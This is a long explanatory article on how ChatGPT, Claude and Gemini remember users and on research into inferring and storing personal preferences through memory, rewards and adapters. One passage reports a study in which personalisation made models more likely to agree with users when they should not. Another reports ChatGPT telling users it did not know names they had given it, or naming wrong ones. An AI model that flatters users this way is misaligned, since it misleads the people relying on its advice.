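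OpenAI changed the system in June 2026, partly to deal with such entries. ChatGPT's memory is now based on "dreaming", OpenAI's name for a background process that goes through many past chats and combines what they reveal about the user. An earlier version had supplemented the saved notes since April 2025, but OpenAI says it was never good enough to work alone. Some users can switch back to the old list.

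Dreaming revises memories as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home asks for takeaway that is still available that night. ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore when it uses the old memory, and restaurants near the user's home in California when it uses the revised one.

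A process that keeps rewriting its notes may also drop one the user still needs. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that ChatGPT does not remember every detail from past chats, and recommends saved memories for anything people always want it to consider.

If the note about the daughter is still stored in November, the software still has to pick it out. ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer. A note about cameras is clearly relevant to a question about "my photography setup", but a remark in a chat about camping is less obviously relevant to a question about dinner. Selection matters even more when the chatbot has access to someone's email, because a whole inbox won't fit into the context. Android Authority reports that Google uses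 a technique called "context packing" to find the details that matter.

Projects, which group chats about one subject, further limit which stored details a chatbot can use. Claude gives each project its own memory, and ChatGPT offers this as an option. Separate memories keep details out of unrelated work. Without that separation, old details can turn up where they don't belong, as when Grush was planning a piece of fiction with Gemini and it brought up an imaginary country from an older story. But if the camping trip had its own project in Claude, the remark about the daughter would stay there, and a dinner question asked elsewhere would get the default answer.

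Once the software has selected a note, it adds the note's text to the context, as part of c in P(y | x, c). ChatGPT may also use a stored location or diet to word a web search, which changes the results the model reads before it answers.

The model may still ignore what it reads. Wang and colleagues had participants ask whether the chatbot knew their name. Among the 251 ChatGPT users who had put their name in their standing instructions, 39% were told that it did not know. The app doesn't have to notice or select these instructions, so the error probably arose when the model replied. ChatGPT also told 36 of the 149 users who had not supplied a name that it knew theirs, and 15 of those names were wrong.

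Small failure rates add up over six steps. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the fact would affect the answer only

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. The 95% is invented, but OpenAI's own test results leave a similar amount of room for failure. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 | 2026 |
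|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate as time passes | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements in a year, but ChatGPT still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. OpenAI scores the final response, so the figures don't show whether the software failed to supply the preference or the model failed to follow it.

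### What the products offer in late 2026

All three products now keep some kind of memory that the user can read and change:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A regularly updated summary, or the older list of saved memories | A list of topics | A summary sorted into categories such as work and relationships |
| Where the information comes from | Past chats, standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, and tasks given to Claude Cowork in the cloud | Past chats, standing instructions, and connected Google services such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube |
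| How to remove a fact | Delete it from memory and from every chat, file or app that contains it | Delete or edit the topic, since deleting the chat leaves it in place | Delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app it came from |

Not everyone has all of these features. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, but only paying users can have Claude search their past chats. Gemini's connections to other Google services are optional. Gemini's memory summary is the newest feature in the table. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that Google officially limits it to adults in the United States who pay for an AI plan, but found it working on a free account abroad.

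Standing instructions are the simplest way to tell a chatbot something permanently. The examples in Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* include "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and "Remember that I don't own a car." The software doesn't have to detect such facts or rate their importance, but the user has to think of the instructions in advance.

People who switch to Claude or Gemini can bring over what their old chatbot remembers about them. The user gives the old chatbot a prompt supplied by the new one, then pastes the reply into the new one. With the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user asks for their instructions about tone and format, personal details such as name, job and family, projects and goals, tools, and preferences and corrections. Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Google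 also accepts a file of the full chat history (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*).

The prompt relies on the old chatbot to report accurately what it has stored. The test with names gives some reason to doubt that it will, although newer models may do better. A full chat history avoids this problem because it contains what the user wrote.

ChatGPT also lets users choose among seven personalities, including Friendly, Candid and Cynical. OpenAI says these guide how ChatGPT communicates, without changing what it can do or which safety rules it follows. The advice itself may also change little. In OpenAI's sample answers to someone who wants quick advice before a big presentation, six of the seven personalities include some form of breathing, while Efficient suggests repeating one core message.

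Other settings adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* illustrates them with eight answers to a request for job interview tips. The answer with more enthusiasm suggests preparing "a few sharp stories" and the one with less warmth "a set of relevant examples", but the advice is almost the same in all eight. Such settings can make answers much more pleasant to read, but two users with different settings would still get the same ideas.

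The Candid personality is the closest to an exception, because OpenAI says it points out risks and gaps. That could reduce the uniform reassurance that Kumar and colleagues found in chatbots' advice. But users choose one personality for all chats, and whether they need to be challenged depends on the situation.

### Facts and style, but few trade-offs

Suppose that two parents ask whether to take a new job. It pays £6,000 a year more but adds an hour of travel on each of 200 working days. The chatbot has the same notes about both of them: their salary, their two children, where they live, and that they like short answers. The extra pay comes to

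£6,000 ÷ 200 hours = £30 per hour

If nothing else matters, the job is worth taking for a parent who values an hour at home at £15, but not for one who values it at £50. The notes help the chatbot work out the £30, but they don't record how much either parent values the time, so the chatbot has no basis for giving them different advice.

Most of what the companies say they store is like the notes in this example. *Dreaming* lists three forms of preference: instructions about how to respond, personal preferences or constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit ones such as living near San Francisco. A constraint rules out some answers but does not rank the rest. If the default probabilities for dinner are 60% pasta, 30% omelette and 10% lentil curry, and a note that someone in the household is vegan rules out the first two, every household with a vegan gets curry. That is an improvement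 for these households, but they all still get the same answer as each other, only in a smaller group.

Past chats may contain better evidence. In OpenAI's fullest example, someone asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests the well-known sights. With memory, it treats strong air conditioning as essential in a hotel, gives wildlife a full day, and ranks the famous food markets last because the user dislikes cramped seating. This answer ranks considerations as well as using facts. But OpenAI picked the example, and the only test of preferences it describes in any detail is whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones.

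A past decision can also show what someone gave up to get something else. Sanglaji gives the example of a user who compared hotels in Barcelona and settled on a neighbourhood. Their choice might show how much extra they would pay for a shorter walk, but in the example Gemini uses the neighbourhood only as another fact to plan an itinerary around.

The safeguards on memory probably also exclude some of the most informative material. Someone's religion or politics may be a better guide than their job title to how they would weigh loyalty against independence, and Claude stores information about religion or politics only if the user opts in. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it makes the memory more useful for drafting a work email than for advising on a family quarrel.

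### What users know about their settings

In the field study, 68% of the ChatGPT users didn't know that the memory store existed, and neither did 55% of those who had something in it. After looking through their stored memories, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might.

At that point, 91% still said they would use memory in future. By the end of the study, after participants had seen the answers from their own accounts, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Wang and colleagues conclude that experience affects people's choices far more than information does.

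The study can't explain this striking drop. Participants may have felt watched, or they may have found the answers no more useful than ordinary ones. The researchers also describe the first question as being about memory and the second about personalisation, so a difference in wording could account for part of the drop. A comparison group that asked the same questions with personalisation off would have helped. Still, the result suggests that leaving a feature on is weak evidence of wanting it.

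Letting people write their own instructions doesn't solve the problem either. In the separate survey of preferences, Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions about which questions a chatbot should give personalised answers to. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalise answers about work, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. Many of the instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Dear Chatbot kindly help me personalize my choices". Some also conflicted with the same person's answers about particular questions.

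### Why companies keep a strong common default

A company has good reasons to put most of its effort into one default, because the default is nearly the whole product for people who never open the settings. The field study did not count these people, but users cannot adjust a memory store they don't know exists. Their reliance on the default is a reason to make it good, but not necessarily narrow. It is also becoming a less persuasive reason to focus on one default, because Claude's memory and ChatGPT's dreaming can fill the per-user context without the user setting anything.

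A single behaviour is also easier to test. ChatGPT's seven personalities and four characteristics, with three settings for each characteristic, already allow

7 × 3⁴ = 567

combinations of style, before anyone adds a memory or an instruction. If these settings affect only the style, a developer can test most of the substance once. Stored facts are harder to handle because they are supposed to change the substance, and the number of possible combinations has no practical limit. A developer who tests only the default can then miss errors that appear in real accounts, as the field study's medical questions suggest.

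Memory also takes more computing power than the default answer, which needs no background process to read old chats and revise notes about the user. OpenAI says it could offer the new memory system to free users only after cutting the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

Another reason for companies that personalise answers to keep one shared model and add text to its context is that users can read and delete the text. This control is incomplete. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the list of sources below an answer may not show everything that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original information in place. Google says that when a user deletes an email, the change may take days to take effect in Gemini. Even so, a user can correct the note "the user is vegan" to "the user's daughter is vegan" in a few seconds,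 whereas they could not find the same mistake by reading a set of weights trained for them.

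## Finding out what a person cares about, and checking that an answer fits

A chatbot's notes about a user can be correct and still leave out what should decide the answer, as with the two parents considering a new job. For example, someone who always picks the shorter of two answers might ask whether to leave a secure job and go freelance. The chatbot can be fairly confident that they would like a short reply. But a short reply can advise staying or leaving, and which advice suits this person depends on how they weigh security against freedom.

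### What the word "preference" covers

People use "preference" for several things that a chatbot would have to learn in different ways:

| Kind | What it is | In the job case |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something true of the person, whatever they want | Their savings would last eight months |
| Taste | A liking that needs no further reason | They like short answers |
| Goal | Something they are trying to bring about | They hope to buy a flat within three years |
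| Value | A standard by which they judge goals and options | They care about security, and about freedom |
| Momentary wish | Something they want now and may not want tomorrow | After a row with their manager, they want someone to tell them to quit |

Chatbots store facts about a user alongside the user's preferences, though a fact is not a preference. A single choice can also reflect several influences at once. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) lists the task and the user's expertise, values, culture and situation as influences on which answer a person prefers. The same user may want one kind of answer when exploring an idea and another when making a critical decision. For example, someone who usually likes short answers might want a longer one to a question about leaving a job.

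A little arithmetic shows why the taste is no help with the decision. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight this person gives to freedom, and score each option as

(1 − w) × security + w × freedom

If staying rates 9 for security and 3 for freedom, and leaving rates 4 and 8, then leaving scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a past choice on the odds:

odds that w > 0.5, after seeing the choice = odds before × P(short | w > 0.5) ÷ P(short | w < 0.5)

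If people who put freedom first choose short answers as often as people who put security first, the last two terms cancel and the odds don't change, even after a thousand such choices. If people who put freedom first did prefer short answers slightly more, a thousand choices would still amount to one weak hint, because they all reflect the same preference.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct evidence of what people care about is what they say about themselves. But a standing instruction such as "I value my freedom" could come from almost anyone, and it doesn't show how much income the person would give up for that freedom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people's stated preferences about an experience varied with when they were asked. An instruction also stays in force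 until the user changes it, so one written before the birth of a child will continue to shape answers afterwards.

A person's choices between answers show how they trade off qualities, but only qualities on which the answers differed. To learn about w, the chatbot would have to offer two answers of similar length, one of which put security first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people who compare answers are usually judging how good an answer is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. They argue that a reward model trained on such judgements is unlikely to work well in other contexts, which limits what a developer can gain by fitting a reward to one person's choices. Choices also come without reasons, so when the person's circumstances change, the chatbot can't tell from the record which old choices still apply.

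Edits are more specific. If the chatbot drafts a resignation letter and the user deletes an offer to stay on part-time, the deletion hints at how much security they would give up. But they may have deleted it for tactical reasons, or the edit may apply only to that letter. The chatbot also sees only the edits people make inside the app. Gârbacea includes editing among the signals that could keep a model up to date, and says the difficulty is telling stable preferences from passing noise.

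A model can guess what a new user cares about from group membership, such as their age or occupation, before the user has done anything. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) tests this kind of guess. A language model estimates a new user's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay for a feature, and a statistical model starts from that estimate. Across seven datasets, the estimate always beat starting from nothing, and it was worth about as much as surveying 6 to 40 people. Most of that value came from the language model's knowledge of the task, and little from what it inferred about the individual. The language model's estimates were also far too confident. Guesses based on group membership go out of date when the person leaves the group or the group changes.

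Past chats may be the richest source of information about what a person cares about, if the model can find the relevant one and recognise that it bears on the current decision. For example, the person may have explained in an earlier chat why they turned down a promotion.

### Inferring a preference from past chats

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models infer a person's preferences from past conversations. A language model invented 252 people whose preferences depend on the circumstances. One of them, a researcher, wants a paper to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr Chen, and computational methods when it is Dr Park. Each of the 756 test cases contains eight past conversations and a new request. In the conversations, the simulated user gradually reveals preferences by complaining about the answers. The model has to work out which preference applies to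 the new request.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models. About half of what it attributed to the user was right (a precision of 49.1%), and it found about two-thirds of what it should have found (a recall of 64.6%). When it saw only the relevant conversations, precision rose to 69.6% and recall to 84.5%. Kim and colleagues also examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that in 86% of them the model had applied a preference from the wrong context. Using a preference was much easier than finding it. Claude's answers scored 9.63 out of 10 when the preference was stated outright, but 7.16 when it had to infer the preference from all eight conversations. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

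In a third of the cases, the user had reversed an earlier preference. Most models did best on these cases, which Kim and colleagues had expected to be hard. This is probably because models rely on the most recent conversations, which are the relevant ones after a reversal. Relying on recent conversations would work badly for someone who explained two years ago why they had left a start-up for a steady job, and has asked mostly about recipes since.

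CUPID is also easier than real use in one respect, because every test case contains the evidence the model needs, whereas a real user's history may contain nothing about security and freedom.

### Preferences that form in the conversation

A person who has never seriously thought about freelancing may not yet have a preference for the chatbot to find. They may form one while they talk, in which case the chatbot's questions help produce the preference it records. The same person may conclude that they care most about security if the chatbot starts with rent and pensions, or about independence if it starts with control over their own time.

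Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, and argue that we should therefore look at what people construct them from. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against one another as far as they can, and then decides. In the job case, the person evaluates how safe and how free each option is, and w describes how they weigh safety against freedom. Even before they have settled on a w, they can usually give reasons. Someone who wants freedom because they look after a parent in the afternoons might be happiest in the same job with different hours, an option they could overlook if asked only whether to stay or leave.

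Sometimes a person weighs two options and can't rank them, yet isn't indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. One sign that a person isn't indifferent is that a small bonus doesn't settle the choice. If someone considering freelancing were indifferent, an extra £500 a year for staying in their job would tip the balance, and for many people it wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that in such cases a good assistant doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person make an informed choice. The answer can still be personal, because the considerations worth raising differ from person to person.

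This is a good reply to the claim that there is nothing to find out, but it only partly answers the worry about influence. A conversation can change people's values as well as their preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which takes up their critique, observes that current training methods still treat preferences as the same for everyone and unchanging, even within pluralist frameworks.

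### Which questions are worth asking

If the chatbot lacks the evidence, it can ask. But a question takes up the user's time, and is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the advice by more than that. Let p be the chance that the chatbot's best guess is right, and v the value of advice that fits, with advice that doesn't fit worth nothing. A question that settles the matter then gains

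v − p × v = (1 − p) × v

With invented figures, and a cost of 1 for each question:

| Question | p | v | Gain | Worth asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does security or freedom matter more to you? | 60% | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Would you like a short answer? | 98% | 2 | 0.04 | No |
| Pasta or curry tonight? | 55% | 1 | 0.45 | No |

The chatbot is almost as uncertain about dinner as it can be, but too little depends on the answer.

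Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, measured how well models ask. They took ten existing tests, in subjects from mathematics to social reasoning, and assigned invented people to the problems, for a total of 10,000 scenarios. Each person cares about a few features of an explanation, such as the amount of jargon or reassurance, and gives each feature a weight. A language model plays the person, answering questions without volunteering anything. The model under test may use up to five turns before it gives its answer, and the score is

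100 × (fit after asking − fit without asking) ÷ (fit with the full profile − fit without asking)

A score of 0 means that asking achieved nothing, and 100 means that it worked as well as reading the person's profile. Across 21 models and ten tests, the highest of the 210 scores was about 40, and 61 (29%) were negative, meaning that trying to personalise the explanation made it fit worse. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (correlation 0.445). Accuracy also fell with personalisation, from 65.2% of problems right with no information about the person to 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% when the models had to ask.

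Li and colleagues point out that PrefDisco covers preferences about communication, not content. A model could therefore score 100 by discovering that our job-seeker likes short answers, without asking about security or freedom.

Much the same team has since tried to choose better questions. The method in Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, first learns from completed profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then picks the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the user the most. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for instance, the next question might be about formal definitions. On four of the PrefDisco tests, with the same kind of scale, the results were:

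| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A small model told to ask informative questions | 5 | 18–31 |
| The same model after reward training | 5 | 55–76 |
| Assuming that everyone has average preferences | 0 | 72–82 |
| Bose and colleagues' method | 5 | 77–87 |

Asking five well-chosen questions gained only four to six points over asking nothing and assuming the user has average preferences. That may not be worth a user's time if the aim is only to learn how they like things explained. The average is less accurate where people disagree sharply, as they may about security and freedom. These users were simulated too, and real people answer less consistently.

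The answers to some questions are useful only for later tasks. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant that helps an invented user with everyday tasks and then has to act while the user is offline. One user avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it, so an assistant that hasn't asked will accept an invitation to one. The benchmark has 20 such users with 284 unspoken rules. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 15.0% to 23.7% of the later tasks by default, and 82.5% to 96.7% when given the rule.

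That gap is partly by design, since Wu and colleagues kept only rules that a helpful assistant would otherwise break. The models' questions are more informative. When the researchers required one question per session, seven of the eight models complied, but only 6% to 10% of their questions related to one of the rules. The models were poor at predicting what would matter later. The job question is easier in this respect, because the chatbot can work out what to ask from the decision itself.

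### Who judges whether the answer fits

Developers often use other models to judge answers, but these models are less reliable where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues, who measured how alike chatbots' answers are, also collected 25 people's opinions of each answer in a smaller set, for a total of 18,750 ratings from 1 to 5 and 12,500 choices between two answers. They compared these with scores from language models, reward models and models acting as judges. They found that the scores tracked people's ratings substantially less well on answers that people disagreed about. The scores also tracked ratings less well among answers of similar average quality, although some of that drop is expected because there are smaller differences in quality to detect.

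The comparison used the average rating, so even a perfect result would not have shown that a model can judge for an individual. An average can hide disagreement, as a pooled reward can, because a score of about 3 can come from 25 lukewarm readers or from a group split between 5s and 1s.

Benchmarks of personalised answers do use information about individuals, but they too replace the user's own verdict with something else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, list the material behind several of them, including these three:

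| Benchmark | Material | What stands in for the user's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| LaMP | Reviews, emails and articles by real people | What the person actually wrote, or the label or rating they gave |
| PersonalLLM | 10,000 open-ended prompts | Combinations of reward models |
| PersonaFeedback | 8,298 pairs of a described person and a question | Annotators' views of what suits that person |

LaMP stays closest to real individuals. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on it as evidence that personalisation works. But those are gains in predicting what people wrote or how they rated something, and the reply our job-seeker would have written is not necessarily the advice they need. PersonalLLM has no human judges, and those in PersonaFeedback judge on behalf of someone else.

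### The swap test

A more direct check would be to give each person two answers to their own question, one made with their context and one with a stranger's, and ask them to pick the better fit without telling them which is which. If the answers made for them fit no better, people will choose them about half the time. With 400 people, chance alone would rarely take the figure outside 45% to 55%. Unlike mutual information, this test would detect a chatbot that reliably gives each person the wrong dish. Adding the default answer as a third option would also show whether personalising had helped, since an answer can fit better than a stranger's and still be worse than the default.

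The stranger has to be chosen carefully. If the answer written for the stranger mentions two children the user doesn't have, the user will reject it for that reason alone. To test whether the chatbot has understood how someone weighs security against freedom, the two answers should use the same facts and differ only in the values they assume. It would also help to ask the user again some months later, when any momentary wish to hear "quit" has passed.

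Researchers have run parts of this test, but it is not clear that anyone has run the whole of it with users judging their own answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, swap individual records from a person's history for similar records from other people. They then measure how much each record raises the probability of what the person really wrote:

specificity = gain from the person's own record − average gain from the matched records

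(Negative gains count as zero.) This separates records that help because they are personal from records that would be good examples for anyone. But the standard is again the person's past behaviour.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a study of models that agree with users when they shouldn't, in which a user's whole profile was swapped for someone else's. The user's own profile raised the rate of this agreement by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question. Someone else's profile changed it by 0.35 points, which was not statistically significant. So the models were responding to the match between profile and question, not just to the presence of a profile, but the effect was harmful.

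In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants judge replies written in their own style for situations at work. Some replies are based on a profile that an AI inferred, and others on the participant's answers to a questionnaire. Both kinds draw on the participant's own information, so the study compares two ways of describing the same person. In an early pilot, participants could not tell which reply suited them when the situations were generic. They could do so only after the researchers set each situation in the participant's own workplace. The same reasoning applies to a swap test, so the people to ask about the job question are those who are actually thinking of leaving a job.

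## Giving each person their own reward or weights

Once a chatbot has learned, from good questions or old chats, how someone weighs security against freedom, it still has to store that knowledge in a form that changes its answers. Today's products would add a sentence such as "The user values security more than freedom" to the context. That sentence leaves out how much more, and a model with poor steerability may give its default advice anyway. Researchers have therefore tried storing this knowledge as numbers, either in a reward that scores answers as that person would or in weights that change the model itself.

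### A reward with a few numbers per person

Training a separate reward model for every user would typically take thousands of comparisons from each of them, according to Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. They split the reward into a shared part and a personal part instead:

r(u, x, y) = w(u) · f(x, y) = w₁(u) f₁(x, y) + w₂(u) f₂(x, y) + …

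Here f is a neural network that scores an answer on several features, and it is the same for everyone. The coefficients w measure how much user u cares about each feature.

Suppose there are two features, security and freedom, and two answers to someone who asks whether to go freelance. Answer A recommends staying until they have a year's savings and scores 3 for security and 1 for freedom. Answer B recommends leaving next month and scores 1 and 3. Ana and Ben have different coefficients, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns their rewards into probabilities:

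| | Coefficients | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 77% |
| Ben | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 31% |

The two users rank the same two answers in opposite order, although they differ in only two numbers. A pooled reward fitted to equal numbers of choices from each user would predict a 54% chance of preferring A. If the two answers started out equally likely, training on that reward at β = 20 would give both users answer A 96% of the time.

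To learn the features, the developer collects comparisons from many people, records who made each one, and fits f and w together. For a new user, the developer keeps f fixed and estimates only the coefficients, which takes much less data. Shenfeld and colleagues further reduce the data needed by choosing pairs of answers about which the current estimate is most uncertain. Their system did as well with 15 such comparisons as with more than 40 random ones.

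The coefficients can only express trade-offs between features the network has learned. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name the features learned from their simulated users, the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A system with only features like these could not distinguish Ana's view of the job from Ben's.

### Turning the reward into an answer

A reward can score answers but not write them, and training a separate model against each user's reward would be expensive. Shenfeld and colleagues leave the shared weights alone and adjust the output during generation. The simplest way is to have the model write several answers and return the one with the highest reward for this user. Other methods estimate, at each token, how much reward the finished answer is likely to earn, and make the promising tokens more probable. The aim is the same distribution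 as in ordinary reward training, but with the user's own reward:

P_u(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × exp(β r(u, x, y))

If the shared model is equally likely to write A or B, then at β = 5, Ana gets A 99.8% of the time and Ben gets it 2% of the time.

The method depends on the shared model producing a suitable answer to choose from. In the earlier example of strong reward training, the model suggested curry only 2% of the time. Sixteen draws from that model would include at least one curry only

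1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of the time, so a vegan would usually get pasta even with a perfect personal reward. A steerable model that read "I am vegan" in its context would suggest curry in nearly every draw, and it would have to write only one answer. Adjustment during generation is therefore better suited to choosing among answers the model already gives fairly often.

Its main advantage is that it doesn't require retraining the model. *EXACT* (2026) recommends this kind of method when only a few of a user's choices are available. *CARD* (2026) combines it with adapters shared by a group of similar users.

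### How many comparisons it takes, and what they gain

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula in *LoRe*, with coefficients that add up to 1. They measured how often the reward correctly predicted which of two answers a new user preferred, where guessing would score 50%. One of their datasets, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries.

| New users | Comparisons from each | Pooled reward | Personal reward |
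|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 annotators judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| 643 PRISM participants | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

A gain of ten points from about four comparisons is impressive, but the Reddit result is a reason for caution. There the gain fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the researchers trained on 150 comparisons from each of the other annotators instead of 100. Better pooled training can evidently close some of the gap.

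Variational preference learning replaces the coefficients with a description of the user, a set of numbers z that a neural network infers from two to eight of the user's choices (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024, *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*). The reward model uses z along with the question and answer. With two kinds of simulated user, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty, accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% for a pooled reward. With four kinds, it was 61%, compared with 53%. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all the users agreed, so the pooled reward had little chance of doing well.

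The method did worse in the PRISM comparison by Bose and colleagues, where it predicted 58.2% of new users' choices, fewer than the pooled reward did. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a possible cause of such results, which is that the reward model learns to ignore z. The researchers tested for this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. If the method is working, the network should infer a very different z for each of them.

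Estimates based on four choices are also uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing factorised rewards for treating a user's coefficients as exact. Grouping users gives each reward more data, but Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) gained very little from it in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*. They divided 21 annotators into two groups and got accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a pooled reward. All three figures are close to guessing, so this is only weak evidence against grouping.

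Predicting which answer someone will choose is easier than writing one they prefer. To test the writing, Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers make 30 comparisons each, and used the first 15 to estimate each volunteer's coefficients. In the other 15, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adjusted for them. They preferred the adjusted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study did not include a swap test, in which volunteers would also see answers adjusted for somebody else, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

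Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, do not use a separate reward. Their method learns ten vectors for each user and places them before the question, as if they were ten tokens of text. Training adjusts these vectors and the shared model together, using direct preference optimisation on comparisons labelled by user. In a test with six simulated users, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers 70% of the time over those of a model given a description of the user's preferences. On PRISM, the method won 62% to 66% of comparisons with a model trained on pooled preferences, even though that model also read what the users had written about themselves. But the PRISM test covered only 76 replies, GPT-4o judged them while playing the part of each user, and a tie counted as a win for both models.

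### An adapter for each person

With an adapter, the model's own probabilities change, so it can produce answers that the shared model rarely would. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, while W has 16.8 million. The developer shows the model a user's past writing or choices and trains only A and B. Doing this for two matrices in each of 32 layers requires

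65,536 × 2 × 32 ≈ 4.2 million numbers

At 16 bits each, that comes to 8.4 megabytes per user, or 8.4 petabytes for a billion users.

Much of this storage may be unnecessary. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) examined individual adapters of this size, each with 4.19 million numbers. They found 32 patterns of change that were common in one group of users, out of about 4,000 possible dimensions. These patterns accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, measured by their squared size, while random patterns accounted for less than 1%. The researchers then built a system that shares components among all users and trains only eight numbers for each person. It beat individual adapters on all 12 measures in six tasks from LaMP, the benchmark based on people's past writing and ratings. Besides the eight numbers, the system needs each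 person's history to select components.

Training takes computing power as well as storage, and phones are especially short of it. In the Google study *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) note that high-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything they do. The weights of one typical phone model take up 3.2 gigabytes even when compressed, and training requires far more memory than answering. They use a hypernetwork, a network that takes examples of a user's writing and outputs a finished adapter. The company trains the hypernetwork once, on its own computers, so the phone doesn't have to train an adapter. They report that the answers were as good as or better than those from individually trained adapters or from examples in the context.

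Augenstein and colleagues recommend using generated adapters for lasting traits such as writing style, and the context for details that matter to the current question. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) supports this division, reporting that adapters trained on one person's history reproduce that person's style but confidently make up facts that the history doesn't contain. An adapter trained on Ana's emails might draft a resignation letter that sounds just like her but gives the wrong notice period. Gârbacea also expects a combination to work best, and argues that prompts can change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

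### Running it for a billion people

Storing 8.4 petabytes would take 420 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, not counting backups. A large company could afford that. Using the adapters quickly is harder. A provider saves money by answering many people at once with one copy of the shared weights. If 1,000 people in such a batch had their own adapters, the chips would also need fast access to 8.4 gigabytes of adapters, and to a different set when other users arrived. Each adapter would add only about 0.4% to the arithmetic for the matrix it modifies. A profile in the context also adds computation, because the model has to process it along with the question.

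The choice of design also affects what happens after the first day:

| | Profile in the context | Reward coefficients | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size per user | 3 kilobytes (500 words) | 12 bytes (six numbers) | 8.4 megabytes |
| Size for a billion users | 3 terabytes | 12 gigabytes | 8.4 petabytes |
| If the company replaces the shared model | Still works | Still works with the same features | Needs retraining |
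| To correct a wrong fact | Edit the sentence | No facts to correct | Retrain without it |

The six numbers reflect a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that adding more than six features improved predictions only slightly.

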